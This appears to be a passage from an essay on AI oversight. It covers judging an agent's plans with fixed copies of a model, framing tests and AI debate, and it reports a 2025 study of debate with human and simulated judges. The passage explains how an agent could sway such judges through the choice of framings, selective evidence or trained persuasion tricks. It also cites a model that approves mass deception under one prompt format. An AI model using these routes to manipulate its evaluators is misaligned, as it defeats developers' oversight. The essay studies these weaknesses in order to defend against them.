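A fixed model has an advantage over any living judge because developers can show identical copies of it the same outcome in different framings, and no copy will have seen the others' versions. This is almost impossible with real people, so each student in the disease problem saw only one version.

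If a developer asked faithful copies of those students both versions of the question, 72% would approve of the sure programme when the wording was about lives saved and 22% when it was about deaths, an average of 47%. The 50-point gap is useful because it shows that the verdict depends on the wording, which the developer couldn't have learned by asking only once. The average is much less useful, because the figures give no reason to treat 47% as the correct level of approval.

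The average also depends on who wrote the list of framings. If a second wording about lives saved also gets 72%, adding it to the list makes the mean (72 + 72 + 22) / 3, or about 55%. The majority moves from the gamble to the sure programme, although the outcomes and the person are the same. An agent that can influence the list can therefore still change the result through how the options are presented.

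Developers could refuse to act on any verdict that varies too much between framings. This would stop an agent from benefiting from wording alone, but it would also block many good plans, since almost any plan with both gains and losses sounds better when described by its gains. Sending the disputed cases to a living person would not settle them, because that person's verdicts also change with the framing.

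Reframing works better when one version includes something that another leaves out. When the two framings of the bets lead to different answers, for example, there is reason to trust the combined version, because it contains everything in the separate one and also shows how the parts add up. So when an agent submits a large plan piece by piece, a sensible rule is to show some copies the whole plan.

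The test doesn't detect selective evidence, because rewording a report doesn't add facts that the judge never received. When the prosecutor's investigation points to guilt, a developer can report the result in ten different ways to ten fresh copies of the judge, and all ten will put the chance of guilt at 50% and convict. The verdicts agree, but half of the people convicted are innocent.

The test is probably most useful for finding added weaknesses. In one of Dragan's examples, someone asks a model whether it would merely make people think they were happy if making them truly happy were hard and costly. The model says no when asked for a yes or no followed by an explanation, on the grounds that the happiness would be fake, but says yes when asked only for a yes or no. Few people would want a judge whose view of mass deception depends on whether it has to explain itself, even if some people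 share the fault. Dragan gave the example in response to the suggestion that developers could simply ask a model what humans want, an approach she thought promising but not ready.

Copies of one model tend to share its weaknesses, so a trick that works regardless of wording will fool them all. Using different models may not help much. In the discussion with Dai, Shah recalled that inputs built to fool one neural network often fool others with different designs, so groups of networks mostly fail on the same inputs.

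### Giving the judge a second advocate

Selective evidence works because only one side selects it. Suppose the judge also hears from a defence lawyer who wants acquittals and can order her own tests, which must also be reported in full. The prosecutor's investigation has left 60 defendants under suspicion, 30 of them guilty, and the judge is about to convict them all. The defence orders a test that proves one of them guilty. Of the remaining 59, 29 are guilty, just under half, so the judge acquits all 59. The prosecutor responds with a test that clears one innocent person. Now 29 of the remaining 58 are guilty, exactly half, so the judge convicts all 58. Each side can keep doing this until no doubtful cases remain. The judge then convicts the 30 guilty people and acquits everybody else, although her reasoning is no better than before.

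Much of this depends on the courtroom's assumptions that both sides can discover anything, neither can lie, and the judge makes no errors. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, tested the idea on people with strong opinions. They recruited 68 judges, half with mainstream beliefs about COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones, and asked them to decide whether factual claims were true. Experts had already checked each claim against scientific articles. In some sessions, two copies of GPT-4o argued for opposite answers over three rounds and the judge could question either. In others, a single copy argued for one answer, which was correct half the time.

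Debate raised the judges' accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%. With a single adviser, it fell from 61.4% to 60.0%. Mainstream judges benefited most, finishing at 71.1% after debate and 55.9% after one adviser. Sceptics also finished higher after debate, at 69.0% against 64.3%, but that difference could easily be chance.

The more interesting result concerns the direction in which people changed their minds. An ideal judge would keep right answers and give up wrong ones. Rahman and colleagues measured both, according to how confident the judge was at the start:

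| Judge's starting confidence | Gave up a right answer: one adviser | Gave up a right answer: debate | Gave up a wrong answer: one adviser | Gave up a wrong answer: debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low (0–40%) | 40.7% | 11.8% | 53.6% | 61.5% |
| Moderate (40–70%) | 35.6% | 20.2% | 46.5% | 50.0% |
| Strong (70–100%) | 26.7% | 13.1% | 41.9% | 33.3% |

In every row, debate cut the share of right answers that judges gave up by a third or more. It had no clear effect on how often they gave up wrong answers, since none of the differences in the last two columns was statistically significant. Debate therefore made these human judges much harder to mislead while leaving them about as teachable, which is close to keeping a person's judgement without the persuadability. It required no theory of which arguments are manipulative.

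The judges remained overconfident, though. Their Brier score, a standard measure of how well confidence matches accuracy, was 0.231 after debate and 0.335 after a single adviser, where lower is better. Answering every question with 50% confidence would score 0.25, so the judges did slightly better than that after debate and considerably worse after a single adviser.

Some of the success may be due to the debaters being evenly matched. Both were the same model, with access to relevant sources, and nobody had trained either one to persuade these particular judges. An agent that had spent thousands of hours searching for ways to persuade a fixed model of its judge would have an advantage, unless developers trained its opponent just as hard. A human opponent would probably not be enough, since AI systems are already more persuasive than champion debaters. Equal training helps when one side omits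 facts, because the other side can supply them. It helps less with a trick that makes the judge accept anything, because both sides would learn to use it and the verdict might depend on who spoke last.

Rahman and colleagues also replaced the human judges with language models told to take on their backgrounds and COVID-19 beliefs. After debate, these simulated judges were right 78.5% of the time, compared with 70.1% for the people and 69.8% for a model with no assigned character. They therefore differed from the people they were meant to copy by about eight points, in the direction developers would want. But language models are trained on a great deal of text about COVID-19, so the simulated judges may have been right more often because they had more information, without being any harder to fool. To test this, one could give people and simulated judges the same debates over invented claims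 that neither could have read about, and let the side arguing for the falsehood train against the simulated judges first.
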